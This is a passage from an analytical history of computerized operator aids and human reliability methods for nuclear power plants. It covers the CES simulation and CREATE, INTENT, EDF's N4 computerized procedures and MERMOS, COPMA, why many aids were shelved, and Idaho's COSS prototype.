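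The other two runs used a harder incident. A power failure of about a minute disabled the condenser and with it the radiation alarm, which is the best clue to a broken tube. The power failure also cut the flow that protects the seals of the reactor coolant pumps, and the seals began to leak, so the reactor was losing water in two places. Both runs used identical plant data and differed only in whether CES knew a limit on how much a seal leak can lower the pressurizer level, which the developers deleted for one run.

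| Seconds into the run | With the limit | Without the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Concludes that the reactor system is leaking | Same |
| 140 | Finds the seal leak, which explains part of the falling level | Finds the seal leak, which explains all of it |
| 230 | Keeps the steam generators' relief lines closed in case a tube has broken | Decides to reopen the relief lines |
| 480 | Diagnoses a broken tube in steam generator C | Never diagnoses the broken tube |

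By 230 seconds, the relief lines were closed to keep radioactive steam from escaping. This left feed and bleed as the best remaining way to cool the reactor, so the program reviewed the reason for closing the lines. Without the limit, it had already explained the falling level and had no further reason to suspect a damaged tube. Reopening all the lines would have released radioactive steam from the damaged steam generator.

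The program stopped searching once it had found an explanation that was true but incomplete. The crew at Three Mile Island made a similar mistake when they attributed the discharge pipe's high temperature to a valve they already knew was leaking. An expert system advising a crew could also make this mistake if it had no rule for the size of a seal leak.

Real crews diagnose a textbook tube rupture in about a minute. In a 1982 EPRI study of display concepts, six experienced crews took between 4.5 and 20 minutes to diagnose a rupture without the radiation alarms. Woods and colleagues then gave three pairs of control room instructors the version with the seal leak. The pairs found the broken tube 13, 17 and 18 minutes after the reactor shut down, compared with just under seven minutes for CES.

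Woods and colleagues wrote that the program's performance "closely paralleled" that of operators. The same incidents were easy or hard for both, but the program was about twice as fast as the instructors in the hardest one. This comparison is rough, because the power failure lasted two to three minutes for the instructors and one minute for the program. The run without the limit represented a highly inexperienced operator and had no human counterpart, since all nine crews eventually found the tube.

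The runs were not an independent test, because the developers drew some of the program's knowledge from the 1982 crews and had to extend its reasoning before it could handle the new incidents. Previously, it registered only whether a reading was rising or falling, so it could not tell a slow decline from one caused by a massive leak. It also had few explanations for a loss of water other than a leak, while real crews checked whether the pressurizer spray was on or the reactor was cooling too fast.

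The log of the successful run ends with the coolant still too hot. According to a comment beside it, the program could not yet reopen the relief lines on the two intact steam generators, but a later section of the same chapter describes the program deciding to do so. Woods and colleagues called the knowledge base "shallow in many areas" and the runs an initial step.

### From simulated errors to probabilities

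CREATE, the Cognitive Reliability Assessment Technique, was meant to bring these findings into a PRA. The analyst starts with an accident sequence from the PRA and adds complications that make it harder to understand, such as a failed sensor, a second fault or two goals that require opposite actions. The analyst then runs each variant in CES with different knowledge and attention settings, looking for the smallest set of conditions that leads to a wrong intention. Finally, the analyst adds the resulting actions to the event and fault trees, including harmful actions missing from the original trees.

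CES itself produces no probabilities. CREATE assumes, as a first approximation, that anyone in the same situation with the same knowledge would do what the program did. The uncertainty is then about whether the situation arises:

probability of the error = probability of the difficult incident × probability that the crew has the limitations set in the run.

The first factor comes from ordinary reliability data. For a missing radiation alarm, the analyst draws a fault tree of every way the alarm could fail, including power failures and badly calibrated sensors. The second factor comes from simulator trials, plant staff or a formal panel of experts.

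Of the nine crews, one found the broken tube by actively looking for it. Four noticed a large difference between the steam generators' levels, and four reacted only when a level kept rising with little or no feedwater. Suppose, for illustration, that the radiation signals are missing in one rupture out of 20. The probability of a diagnosis at this last stage is then

0.05 × 4/9 ≈ 0.022.

Nine crews are too few to estimate the second factor precisely. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 14 to 79 percent, so the result could be between 0.007 and 0.039. Three of the nine crews were also instructors who had faced a different version of the incident.

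Ed Dougherty, John Wreathall and David Gertman, all specialists in human reliability, worked through a tube rupture example at a workshop in July 1988. The CES runs were not finished, so the developers supplied hypothetical outputs, based partly on the records of real crews. The workshop could test how CREATE fits into a PRA, but not whether the simulation's predictions were accurate. The participants called CES and CREATE the best available tool for identifying problems in diagnosis and decision-making after an abnormal event. They also wanted it to cover more kinds of incidents and to have an interface more analysts could use.

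The example was most useful for raising questions that plant engineers could investigate, whereas a bare probability of failed diagnosis would have given them nothing to follow up. A crew that diagnosed the rupture late might cool the reactor by releasing steam from all the steam generators, including the damaged one. The damaged steam generator might also fill until water entered the steam lines, which could then break. The procedures gave the crew no reason to suspect a ruptured tube until the high-level alarm came on.

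Woods and colleagues had also listed operator aids among the changes an analyst could test on CES before installation. An analyst could, for instance, add to the virtual display board a message comparing the steam generators' levels and see whether the program found the broken tube sooner. Such a test would link an aid to the specific error it prevents, which a time-reliability curve cannot do, but none of the three evaluations included one.

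### One simulated operator and many crews

Each CES run follows one path, but real crews' times on the same incident differed by many minutes. An analyst can represent this variation by running CES with different settings, and must then estimate how many real crews match each one. These estimates still depend on expert judgment, which the simulation was meant to make more rigorous, although the questions are easier to answer. For example, an instructor can probably estimate how many operators know the size of a typical seal leak more reliably than how many would misdiagnose a tube rupture. CES also represents a single supervisor, so the effects of teamwork enter only through the analyst's estimate of how many crews work well together.

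A simulation run that ends in an error shows that the error is plausible, but not how often it happens. Woods and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had a general way to convert the difficulty of an incident into a probability of failure.

Woods had criticised analysts for concentrating on textbook accidents. Dougherty (1993), in *Context and human reliability analysis*, agreed that harder versions of these accidents are more informative about human performance. He objected, however, that they may contribute little to the total risk, because every added instrument failure makes an already rare accident rarer.

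Whether hard ruptures contribute more failures than textbook ones depends on how much harder they are. If crews fail in one textbook rupture in 10,000 and in 40 percent of the hard ones, the hard ones contribute more failures once they exceed about one rupture in 4,000. Complications can also share a cause, as in the test incident, where one power failure disabled the alarm and damaged the seals. Multiplying the separate probabilities of those two complications would greatly underestimate the chance of both occurring together.

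The effort the method requires is a harder objection to answer. CES ran on a specialised computer linked to a full plant simulator. Five complications, each present or absent, give 32 variants of one accident, and four knowledge settings bring the total to 128 runs. Most of the effort would go into the knowledge base, which the developers had to extend using procedures, interviews and crew records before it could handle a tube rupture. An analyst using a time-reliability curve needs little more than an estimate of the time available.

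### INTENT and the argument about context

Gertman, Blackman and colleagues (1992), at the Idaho National Engineering Laboratory, wrote in *INTENT* that CES "holds some promise", but their own, simpler method needs no simulation. They compiled a list of 20 errors of intention from sources that included more than 250 reports of human errors at plants. Seven specialists then estimated the probability of each error under the best and the worst conditions. One error on the list, in which a crew facing several faults deals with the minor one, closely resembles the failed CES run. Its estimated probability ranges from 0.0012 under the best conditions to 0.12 under the worst.

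The analyst rates 11 performance shaping factors at the plant from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). Weights from the same specialists combine the ratings into a score *x* between 100 and 500. With *U* and *L* as the upper and lower estimates, the probability *p* follows from

ln *p* = (ln *U* + ln *L*)/2 + Φ⁻¹((500 − *x*)/400) × (ln *U* − ln *L*)/3.29,

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. A plant with middling ratings scores about 300, which gives 0.012 for the crew that deals with the minor fault.

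The published example concerns staff who violate a procedure and use their own formulas. Its score of 257 gives an error probability of 0.011. The example uses the bounds for that error but the weights for a different error on the list. Correcting the weights raises the score only to 263 and leaves the probability at 0.011, because the weights are nearly all alike. An operator aid that raised the interface rating from 2 to 5 would lower the probability in this example by only about 15 percent, regardless of what the aid did.

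Gertman and colleagues advised analysts to use the figures judiciously until field data could replace them. They intended the figures only for crews already in a situation that invites such an error, and the analyst has to identify that situation separately.

Dougherty put INTENT in the "give-me-a-number" school of risk assessment, though he conceded that this was unfair. He objected that a generic entry such as "circumvent procedure with potentially catastrophic consequences" leaves out the context, meaning what the crew wants, believes and has been told at that moment. A utility cannot act on such an entry, but it could act on a specific prediction, such as that a crew will delay feed and bleed because the auxiliary feedwater pumps often fail to start and the staff doubt that feed and bleed will work.

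Dougherty's main example was the decision to start feed and bleed. A risk study of Arkansas Nuclear One had attributed failures to start it mostly to misdiagnosis. Dougherty found that hard to believe, because after any shutdown the new procedures make the crew check whether the steam generators are removing heat. He thought the real difficulty was a conflict of goals, since feed and bleed protects the core but leads to a long shutdown that restoring the feedwater would avoid. He also doubted the NRC investigators' finding that the Davis-Besse crew had been unaware that their steam generators were dry, though he offered no new evidence. If he was right about the decision, it would be a mistake for a risk study to credit a diagnostic aid with shortening such delays, because misdiagnosis is not their main cause.

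Dougherty wanted analysts to map the crew's goals and their conflicts, lay out the accident's decision points, work through the procedures and interview operators before estimating any probability. He thought simulations such as CES were useful for showing what follows from an analyst's assumptions. CES could represent the conflict over feed and bleed. In the harder tube rupture, it searched for a way to restore the other cooling options before accepting feed and bleed, much as the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse waited for his feedwater pumps. However, CES did this because of the value of −5 that its developers had assigned.

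In 1990 Woods and colleagues planned to run CES on several more incidents of interest to the NRC and were considering linking it to the agency's training simulator in Chattanooga. They reported no plant PRA that had used CES. Three years later, Dougherty wrote that plant studies relied mainly on step-by-step methods such as THERP and on time-reliability curves, and that methods built around context could not yet produce probabilities. CES therefore probably played little or no part in the individual plant examinations of those years, though a later study may have used it.

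## Computerized procedures in the French N4 plants

Within a few years of Dougherty's article, Électricité de France (EDF), which runs the French nuclear plants, had a context-based method that did produce probabilities, and used it in its risk studies. EDF developed the method for the N4, a series of four large pressurized water reactors at Chooz and Civaux that started up between 1996 and 1999. N4 crews work at computer screens, where they also follow their emergency procedures. According to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Feedback from computerized plants*, this was a world first, and EDF's older plants were at most "semi-computerized".

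### How much a procedure on a screen can do

Computerized procedures differ in how much of the operator's work they take over. A step might tell the crew to start emergency injection if the coolant is less than 30 degrees below boiling.

| Grade | What the computer does | What the operator still does |
|---|---|---|
| Text on a screen | Shows the step | Finds the reading, compares it with the limit, acts, and finds the next step |
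| Text with live data | Shows the step beside the current margin, say 22 degrees | Compares, acts, and finds the next step |
| Automatic evaluation | Also reports that the condition for injection is met | Checks the result, acts, and finds the next step |
| Guidance | Also recommends which path to follow | Accepts or overrides the recommendation, and acts |

Each grade saves the operator some work, but it also removes an occasion for looking closely at the plant.

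The N4 system, called KIC, automatically checks the steps of the procedures against the state of the plant and recommends the course of action its designers chose for that state. The operator still gives the orders. Tech Monitor reported that when EDF presented the Chooz control room, its project chief Jean-Claude Legendre said the room was no more automatic than earlier ones and was meant to give operators more information. In *Operating procedures and man-machine interface*, Appell and Chambon (1998) write that EDF generally preferred manual to automatic operation and relied on several people in the crew to catch each other's mistakes.

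The guidance is therefore advisory, but KIC as a whole is more than an operator aid because the crew uses it to send commands to the plant. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International describes four workstations, each with three graphic screens and three touch screens, and a large wall panel that shows the main readings and the state of the main equipment.

### Procedures that follow the state of the plant

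In 1982 EDF began to develop a state-based approach, its counterpart to the American symptom-based procedures. It was meant to replace event-based procedures, which a crew could use only after identifying the accident. Under the new procedures, the crew answers questions like those in the status trees of a safety parameter display. The answers determine the strategy, and the crew keeps returning to the questions as the accident develops.

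In *Human reliability data, human error and accident models*, Le Bot (2003) counts these procedures among the defences that allow for operators' failures. If an operator wrongly stops a pump, the next round of questions should lead the crew to discover that there is too little water, whatever they believe about the cause. Computers are also well suited to repetition, and EDF wanted KIC to monitor the plant's condition in cycles while helping the crew with the emergency procedures.

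EDF planned to use the new state-based instructions in its plants from 1989. *Design and validation of state based accident control instructions* (1988) reported that simulator tests had shown them to be effective for more than "simple" accidents. The approach continued after the N4 series. When ONR, the British nuclear regulator, assessed the later EPR reactor, it found that the safety claims about operators assumed state-based procedures, so a future operating company would have to justify using anything else.

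### What the operator confirms

Suppose an N4 crew has a leak and reaches the injection step above. The margin is 22 degrees, so the procedure calls for injection.

| What the operator does | What KIC finds | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Starts injection | Agreement with the procedure | The crew moves on |
| Overlooks the step | A discrepancy | The operator notices the slip and starts injection |
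| Leaves injection off on purpose | A discrepancy | The operator confirms the choice, and injection stays off |

The example is only an illustration, but Le Bot, a researcher at EDF, describes the same logic. The automatic check reduces errors in carrying out simple actions. If KIC finds an error and the operator confirms it anyway, Le Bot treats this as a deliberate departure from the procedure and a further layer of protection, because the operator can adapt a general procedure to the situation.

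This protection is valuable when the procedure or a sensor is wrong and the operator is right, but it is much weaker when the operator is confident but wrong. The operators at Three Mile Island cut back injection on purpose. A request to confirm might have made them reconsider, but they could have just confirmed. If KIC and the operator both rely on the same faulty reading, KIC detects no discrepancy.

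### Trials before and after start-up

From 1984, EDF ran more than 300 tests on full-scale simulators to observe crews in simulated accidents. Each test lasted one to three hours. The crews came from working plants, used their own documents and did not know the scenario in advance, while trainers played the people outside the control room. For the N4, EDF validated the computerized control room with tests on a prototype called S3C, and Le Bot calls these tests the first source of information about emergency operation there.

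Le Bot's findings are qualitative. Crews' actions resulted from an interplay between their own diagnosis and the one implied by the procedures, and between their own strategy and the designers'. Their behaviour could not be sorted into correct operation and error, as a machine's might be. Le Bot does not say how often crews followed, doubted or overrode the guidance, or how often they were right to override it. He also does not compare errors or response times with those in a conventional control room. The tests therefore give good reason to study crew and computer together, but they do not measure the computer's benefit.

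Nuclear Engineering International reports that operators used the state-based procedures in commissioning tests, such as a loss of outside power, and that this led to "calm testing periods". Because these tests were planned, they provide little evidence of how a crew would use the guidance in an unexpected accident.

### When the computers fail

If the computers fail, the crew moves to an auxiliary panel with conventional controls. KIC has no safety classification, according to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Computerization a success*, whereas the protection system is in the highest class. The auxiliary panel is therefore very important, and crews who normally work at screens must stay skilled on a panel they rarely use.

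The computers caused trouble at first. Development took about 15 years. The system proved too slow after delivery to the site in 1993–1995 because its designers had underestimated the flow of data from the plant, so EDF installed more powerful equipment and filters. Other problems were harder to solve, including malfunctions and an unusually high rate of undetected faults. EDF responded with tighter specifications, longer intervals between versions and stricter acceptance tests.

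By about 2000, the fifth version at Chooz had met its availability targets over the equivalent of five reactor-years, with no wrong orders and no computer-related event that compromised safety. This record is far better than that of the American safety parameter displays. However, the article reads like an account by people involved in the project, and five reactor-years without an event are compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a rate of up to about 0.6 events per reactor-year.

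EDF put the guidance into the main control system instead of adding a separate aid because optional aids had run into a dilemma. As Le Bot recalls it, an aid was either essential, and so could not be optional, or superfluous, and so useless. This goes a little too far, since a second opinion can be useful without being essential. But the dilemma did apply to an aid that a plant's safety case could not rely on, and the N4 avoided it by giving every crew the same guidance and a conventional panel to fall back on.

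### Why EDF gave up counting errors

EDF's first human reliability method, FH6, combined ideas from THERP and the HCR model with EDF's own simulator data and expert judgment. It relied heavily on departures from procedure. Le Bot gives several reasons why this did not work for the N4.

Data on how often crews departed from procedure went out of date quickly, because figures collected under EDF's event-based procedures no longer described what crews did once EDF switched to state-based ones.

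The method also treated the procedure as the standard of correct operation. It therefore counted an error when a crew rightly departed from an unsuitable step, but not when the crew followed it. In the N4 the procedure is part of the system under assessment, so the method would have assessed the system partly against itself.

A single error almost never leads to an accident, because the operator, a colleague, the safety engineer and the procedure's repeated checks must all fail to correct it. If these four defences each failed independently one time in 100, they would all fail together one time in 100 million. Accidents happen more often than that, so the defences must fail for shared reasons.

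The last two objections apply to any control room, although they are harder to ignore when a computer shares the work. The objection about independence is weaker against THERP itself, which adjusts for dependence between errors. But these adjustments raise the probability of the next error without explaining why a whole crew might go wrong together, which EDF wanted to understand.

### MERMOS

EDF's replacement was MERMOS, whose French name roughly means a method for assessing how operators carry out safety missions. A mission is something the crew, procedures and interface must achieve together after an accident begins, such as starting feed and bleed within 35 minutes. Arnaud (2010), in *Modeling analyses and data in human reliability*, a thesis written at EDF, reports that EDF had come to use MERMOS for all its reactors.

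The analyst starts from the three things a mission needs and asks how each could fail:

- **Diagnosis:** there is none, or it misrepresents the situation or the state of the plant.
- **Strategy:** there is none, or it is the wrong one.
- **Action:** nobody acts, or somebody does the wrong thing.

For each kind of failure, the analyst invents concrete scenarios, which Pesme, Le Bot and Meyer (2007) use to explain the method as a set of little stories of failure. Each story describes features of the situation, a way of working that the crew adopts because of them, and a reason the crew keeps to it for too long. EDF calls this way of working a CICA, from the French for an important configuration of emergency operation. A CICA has to make sense to the crew and would succeed in slightly different circumstances.

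Le Bot illustrates this with the Three Mile Island accident. The crew first concentrated on managing what looked like too much injection, then on keeping the plant stable. The second approach lasted partly because the shift supervisor, the person best placed to question it, was out of the control room for about 40 minutes. The analysis shows that the concepts can describe a known accident, which is easier than foreseeing an unknown one.

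The probability that the mission fails is the sum over all the stories, plus a remainder:

*P* = *p*₀ + Σ (*p*(situation) × *p*(way of working, given the situation) × *p*(crew keeps to it)).

The remainder *p*₀, between 0.00003 and 0.0003, accounts for scenarios nobody can imagine. The analyst chooses the other terms from a fixed scale: 0 for impossible, 0.01 for very improbable, 0.1 for improbable, 0.3 for probable, 0.9 for very probable and 1 for certain.

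### A worked example

*Review of advances in human reliability analysis of errors of commission* (Reer, 2008) reproduces parts of an EDF analysis of a leak through a stuck-open relief valve, in which the mission is to avoid switching off the injection pumps for more than an hour. The elements of the two stories below come from that analysis, except for the last line of each, which follows Arnaud's account of the method, and the probabilities, which are invented.

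| Story | Element | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnosis | An operator stops the pumps by accident, for instance in a test | 0.01 |
| | The operator has wrong information about the water level | 0.01 |
| | The supervisor and the safety engineer have the same information | 0.9 |
| | The crew works through the procedure step by step | 0.9 |
| | The crew keeps to this for the hour | 0.9 |
| Wrong strategy | The crew thinks there is enough water | 0.1 |
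| | Pressure in the containment rises sharply | 0.3 |
| | The safety engineer is absent or follows the crew | 0.3 |
| | The supervisor follows the crew | 0.9 |
| | The crew thinks ahead to a later objective | 0.3 |
| | The crew concentrates on the containment | 0.3 |
| | The crew keeps to this for the hour | 0.3 |

In the first scenario, nobody restarts the pumps because the water level seems adequate. In the second, the crew stops the pumps to limit the flow of steam into the containment. The products give these scenarios probabilities of about 0.00007 and 0.00022. Adding a remainder of 0.0001 gives a probability of about 0.0004 that the mission fails.

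The stories also show where KIC could help. In the first, the crew follows the procedure on the basis of a bad reading. If KIC uses the same reading, it will support the same action. In the second, KIC should display a warning that stopping the pumps departs from the procedure, and the crew can confirm its choice. An analyst might lower the last probability from 0.3 to 0.1 if they thought this warning would make some crews reconsider. The total would then fall by 37 percent, to about 0.00025. Analysts using MERMOS can thus credit a computerized procedure with a specific effect in a specific story.

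### The reliance on expert judgment

The weakness is that nobody measured the 0.3 or the 0.1. Reer objects that analysts judge most of the elements directly, although many of these elements are crew decisions as hard to predict as the failure itself. The chance that an operator would accidentally stop the pumps, for example, might deserve its own reliability analysis. Reer also found no fully documented example among the published descriptions, so an outsider could not repeat an analysis and compare the results.

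On this scale, a small disagreement between analysts can change the result substantially, even when neither has made an obvious mistake. If a second analyst rates three elements of the wrong strategy as very probable instead of probable, each rises from 0.3 to 0.9 and the story becomes 27 times as likely. The total rises from 0.0004 to about 0.006, roughly fifteenfold.

EDF's defence is that a story broken into small pieces is easier to judge than a bare probability of failure. Its analysts also watch crews on simulators, discuss their estimates with each other and adapt earlier analyses. This helps keep the estimates consistent, but estimates copied from one another can all be wrong. The earlier analyses were also hard to reuse. Arnaud counted 957 missions and 13,165 features of situations in EDF's database, and similar cases were hard to find because analysts had described them in their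 own words.

French risk studies of 1990, using simulator data and mostly THERP values, put the probability of wrongly stopping injection after a leak at 0.000054. That is within the range that MERMOS reserves for unimagined scenarios alone. EDF chose the range by judgment, based on values from its earlier method. Like the minimum in SPAR-H, it limits the credit that analysts can give any aid. Such a minimum seems prudent, since the same review gives estimates for this error from other methods that run from 0.00001 to 0.1, depending on the method and the kind of leak.

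IRSN, the French public institute for nuclear safety, examined these judgments when EDF used MERMOS in a risk study of its 1,300-megawatt plants. It used its own model to check the missions that could most affect the ranking of accident sequences, and reviewed EDF's justifications for the values that came from experts. IRSN (2013) raised a similar issue about a different EDF model, for the later stages of an accident, whose figures rested on expert judgment alone. IRSN asked EDF to supply supporting evidence in future studies.

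### Beznau and COPMA

Measurements of how computerized procedures affect operator error would give such judgments a firmer basis, and a few other systems of the period might have supplied them. At Beznau in Switzerland, the plant's owner, NOK, installed a Westinghouse system for emergency procedures. NS Energy reports that NOK had to develop a new way of running the control room for it, which gave the operators at the control boards a larger role. Any improvement at Beznau would therefore be hard to attribute to the software alone.

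Converse ran a controlled test of the second version of the Halden project's COPMA, in which eight teams operated a scaled-down reactor facility with paper procedures and with COPMA. In the accident scenarios, they made about half as many errors with COPMA but took longer to start the procedure. In normal operation there was no difference in errors or time, and ratings of mental workload did not differ consistently.

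Halving the errors is a substantial benefit, but with only eight teams the estimate is rough. The delay at the start matters less in a slow leak than in a fast accident like the one at Davis-Besse. An analyst could reasonably use the result to reduce the probability of slips in following a written procedure. The result gives no reason to change the second story in the MERMOS example, in which the crew understands the procedure and decides not to follow it.

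## Why many aids were shelved and what has returned

EDF could build its guidance into the N4 control system because it was designing the whole control room. Developers of most other aids of the period had to fit them into control rooms that already ran without them, and few succeeded.

### Four fates

| Fate | Example | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Never finished | EPRI's plant-wide disturbance analysis system (DASS), 1982 | A feasibility study listed 14 functions, from checking instruments to monitoring procedures, but the system appears never to have reached a control room |
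| Finished but not installed | An expert system for the equipment that cools a shut-down reactor, 1988 | The developer, Odetics, tested a demonstration unit on the Zion plant's simulator |
| Installed but ignored | Safety parameter displays at several American plants, 1984–1987 | Managers told operators not to use them |
| Absorbed into a plant computer | The emergency procedure tracker at Kuosheng, 1989 | During its trial it ran on the same computer as the safety parameter display |

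The alarm diagnosis system at Savannah River fared better. According to Uhrig, the plant had integrated it into operator training and the emergency procedures by 1989.

Developers wrote papers about new prototypes but seldom about abandoned ones, so it is hard to trace how these projects ended. The Odetics system may have gone further after 1988. In 1985, W. E. Büttner, who had helped to build STAR, described an advanced support system for German plants and planned to test it with operators on a simulator. Ulrich, Lew and colleagues (2015) reported in *A Computerized Operator Support System Prototype* that they had no information on the test results or on any installation. Explanations of why aids disappeared therefore rest partly on inference.

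### The cost of models and the burden of proof

The builders of disturbance analysis systems complained early about the cost of modelling each plant. The IAEA's 1996 meeting in Manchester described how that cost grew. The number of rules a program needs may rise exponentially with the number of signals it takes in. Plants also lose design records as they age, particularly records of small changes, which makes a model harder to build and to keep correct. One real-time system let plant staff enter their own rules so that the plant would not need specialists. But the rule language was complicated, the quality checks were elaborate and the interface was poor, so the plant's engineers became specialists themselves.

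The expected return on these aids mattered as much as their cost. Cost alone does not explain why many were shelved, because the tracker at Kuosheng needed only about 250 rules and Savannah River began with about 40 alarm trees. The NRC estimated that disturbance analysis would save a net $500 million, which is about $130,000 per plant per year, or less than the cost of half a day of replacement power. That estimate rested on an untested assumption about how many transients the systems would prevent, and a utility that doubted the assumption had little reason to buy a system.

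Uhrig thought in 1989 that the adequacy of verification and validation would undoubtedly be a major issue. American utilities seemed reluctant to install expert systems that might interact with safety-related equipment until such questions were settled. In 1996, participants at the Manchester meeting still found no fully developed, reliable method for verification and validation, and expected regulators' acceptance of artificial intelligence always to lag behind its development. The IAEA wrote in 1997 that safety and licensing considerations had restricted new digital technology in nuclear plants generally.

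The burden of proof explains why aids stayed away from safety equipment, but it is a less convincing reason for shelving the rest. Utilities could install most advisory aids without the NRC's prior approval, and the rules did not stop them from buying a program that diagnosed feedwater faults. The Kuosheng tracker dealt with emergency procedures, where the burden should have been heaviest, but engineers could check it against a written text.

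### Poor data and distrust

There is good evidence, especially from the record of the safety parameter displays, that weak plant data systems were one reason many aids were shelved. Older control rooms also had no ready source of data for an aid, because each instrument was wired directly to its own sensor. Ulrich and colleagues concede that the digital technology of the time was marginal for a highly capable aid.

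Computing speed was less of an obstacle for modest aids, since both EPRI's first disturbance analysis system and the Kuosheng tracker worked within seconds. Savannah River avoided most of the data problem by connecting its computer to the existing alarms.

Operator distrust is harder to separate from bad data. Operators used the reliable displays and avoided the unreliable ones, so distrust looks more like a result of poor systems than a separate reason they were shelved. In 1989 Uhrig asked whether users would have confidence in an expert system, and whether they might depend on it so much that they ignored other indications.

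### Procedures that did not need the event's name

In December 1982 the NRC told utilities to adopt function-oriented emergency procedures, the same year EPRI published its feasibility study of the plant-wide DASS. Operators can follow these procedures without identifying the event, so a computer that identified it became less urgent. Westinghouse took this reasoning furthest in its risk study for the AP600, which left out diagnosis errors.

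Ulrich and colleagues describe the same effect in the procedures for abnormal events, which crews use to handle a fault before it forces a shutdown. They write that "a perfect understanding of changing plant conditions is not necessary". For example, a crew can respond effectively to a coolant leak inside the containment building without knowing exactly where it is. Ulrich and colleagues do not claim that the procedures ended the demand for aids. The record suggests that the demand changed, as developers moved from programs that named the fault to programs that followed the procedure, including the Kuosheng tracker, COPMA and the N4 system.

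The procedures also left some diagnosis to the crew. An operator has to match the symptoms to the right abnormal procedure and then work through its diagnostic steps, perhaps with only minutes before an automatic shutdown. Cho and Lee write that the number and complexity of these procedures make it difficult to choose the right one in large pressurized water reactors. Symptom-based emergency procedures therefore weakened the case for diagnostic aids much more after a shutdown than before one. The first EPRI system was meant to prevent shutdowns, and the newer aids have returned to that purpose.

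### New plants, changing fashions and risk credit

American utilities ordered no new reactors for about three decades after 1978, which removed the easiest opportunity to install an aid. Uhrig expected expert systems to be "a natural addition" to the control systems of the next generation of plants, and thought upgrades and life extension might bring them into older ones. Participants at the Manchester meeting agreed that a new plant offered better records and more chance to influence the control system, although its staff were hard to reach during commissioning. France's N4 plants fit this explanation. But Beznau was an existing plant when it installed computerized procedures, and Japan's new Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 and 7 reactors combined screens with mechanical instruments and controls. Ulrich and colleagues attribute the mixed control rooms of that generation to caution about software.

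The general decline of expert systems probably hurt later projects. J. Fandrich and W. Metzner of Siemens told the Manchester meeting that a large number of expert system projects had failed, in many cases because the programs represented uncertain knowledge badly. An expert might call a reading "high" without having an exact limit. Their program for water chemistry kept the if-then rules but used fuzzy logic, which lets a reading count as "high" to a degree between 0 and 1. By then neural networks were attracting much of the enthusiasm.

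The loss of interest in expert systems in the 1990s cannot explain why some aids had already stalled. The displays were in trouble by 1985, while expert systems were still spreading, and many of the stalled aids were not expert systems.

The lack of a demonstrated safety gain in risk models held back operator aids mainly through regulation. NRC staff came closest to citing it as a reason when they declined to require disturbance analysis because its safety benefit was too uncertain. A measured benefit might have persuaded the NRC to require more aids. However, the NRC had required the safety parameter display without one, and EDF adopted computerized procedures for reasons that did not depend on a lower risk estimate.

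Ulrich and colleagues suggest another cause, at least for the United States. They say the industry's effort to improve how crews work, through measures such as repeating instructions aloud and checking each other's actions, "apparently" overtook the work on aids. They were proposing a new aid, so they had some reason to prefer the idea that the old ones were overtaken rather than unsuccessful. But their explanation is compatible with the industry's response to a series of safety lapses in 2010. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's own safety body, recommended better oversight, knowledge and use of error-reduction methods, and introduced no new technology.

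### The Computerized Operator Support System

Idaho National Laboratory's Computerized Operator Support System (COSS) combines several kinds of 1980s aid: alarm processing, signal validation, fault diagnosis and computerized procedures. It grew out of the laboratory's 2012 study of faults that a plant could withstand if the crew acted quickly enough. The first version covered the chemical and volume control system, which draws off some of the reactor's coolant, cleans it and pumps it back.

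The 2015 design takes a crew through a fault in five steps:

1. A diagnostic program detects an unexpected trend, and a message describes the symptom.
2. The program tests whether the trend is physically possible given the other readings. If it is not, a sensor has probably failed.
3. If the fault is real, the message changes to the likely cause, with a probability attached.
4. A clock shows how long the crew has before it must take drastic action, such as shutting the reactor down.
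5. The screen lists possible remedies. The operator chooses one, and the matching procedure opens with live plant values beside its steps.

The diagnostic program came from Argonne National Laboratory. Ulrich and colleagues called it PRODIAG in 2015 and PROAID in later work. It needs only a description of how pipes and components connect and data recorded in steady operation, from which it learns normal behaviour. It then looks for departures from the system's balance equations. Engineers therefore do not have to draw a separate tree for each fault, which removes much of the work that disturbance analysis required.

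The remedies are still expensive because someone has to work out a response for every fault the program might find. Ulrich and colleagues estimated in 2015 that a database of these responses would probably make the system several times as expensive as an ordinary digital control system. They thought this easy to justify when a day's outage costs $500,000 to $1 million, but they did not estimate how many outages the aid would prevent, the figure on which the NRC's ranking of disturbance analysis depended.

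*Operator-in-the-Loop Study for a Computerized Operator Support System (COSS)* (Ulrich, Lew and colleagues, 2017) reports two rounds of tests in Idaho's full-scale simulator. Two crews of three licensed operators took part in August 2016, and a third crew from the same plant took part in August 2017. The developers connected live diagnosis from PROAID only for the second round, which included two new faults.

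| Fault | PROAID | Ordinary alarms | What the crew made of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small leak in the letdown line | Detected it within 18 seconds, but could not give its exact location or tell a leak from a blockage | Would not have sounded for 26 minutes | Found the early warning useful, but wanted the screen to point to the reduced flow |
| Failed seal on a reactor coolant pump | Detected it within a few seconds and traced it to the seal | Stayed silent, because the leak was too small | Diagnosed the seal leak within two minutes |

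The result for the first fault does not justify crediting the aid with almost 26 extra minutes on a time-reliability curve, because 18 seconds is the program's response time rather than the crew's, and an attentive crew might have noticed the falling flow before any alarm. No crew faced either fault without the aid. In 2016 the crews used both conventional panels and COSS, but the simulated temperature controller failed in a slightly different way in each version. Ulrich and colleagues judged all the results qualitatively because they had too few operators for useful statistics.

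The operators liked the system but identified problems familiar from the 1980s. Highlighting a component might direct them to the wrong information. A crew reading procedures on the panel might concentrate on the screen and miss the rest of the plant. The operators also wanted to see how PROAID reached its conclusions so they could check them. Ulrich and colleagues add that existing plants may have too few sensors for this kind of diagnosis, which is partly why the program could not pinpoint the leak.

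A second version, for the turbine controls, gave less detailed advice. It marked the suspect component, described the problem and, where possible, replaced a wrong reading with an estimate and notified the operator of the change. The operator could dismiss the warning. Ulrich and colleagues hoped that seeing the component among its neighbours would help operators judge whether the diagnosis was right. But replacing readings carries the same danger as in the Ohio State program, because a mistaken diagnosis could replace a true value on the screen with a false one. The trial could not test this because the developers had not built the turbine version's detection model and only demonstrated four chosen scenarios.

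By 2015, according to Ulrich and colleagues, American rules prohibited operators from controlling a plant through on-screen controls in a computerized procedure. The developers of COSS therefore removed those controls, and the automatic execution of steps, from the version they tested with crews. They expected a plant would need licence amendments to use COSS. PROAID's output was also not meant for people to read, so somebody had to translate it into the language of the plant's procedures, a problem the rule-based systems mostly lacked. The three-year project ended in 2017 with a prototype.

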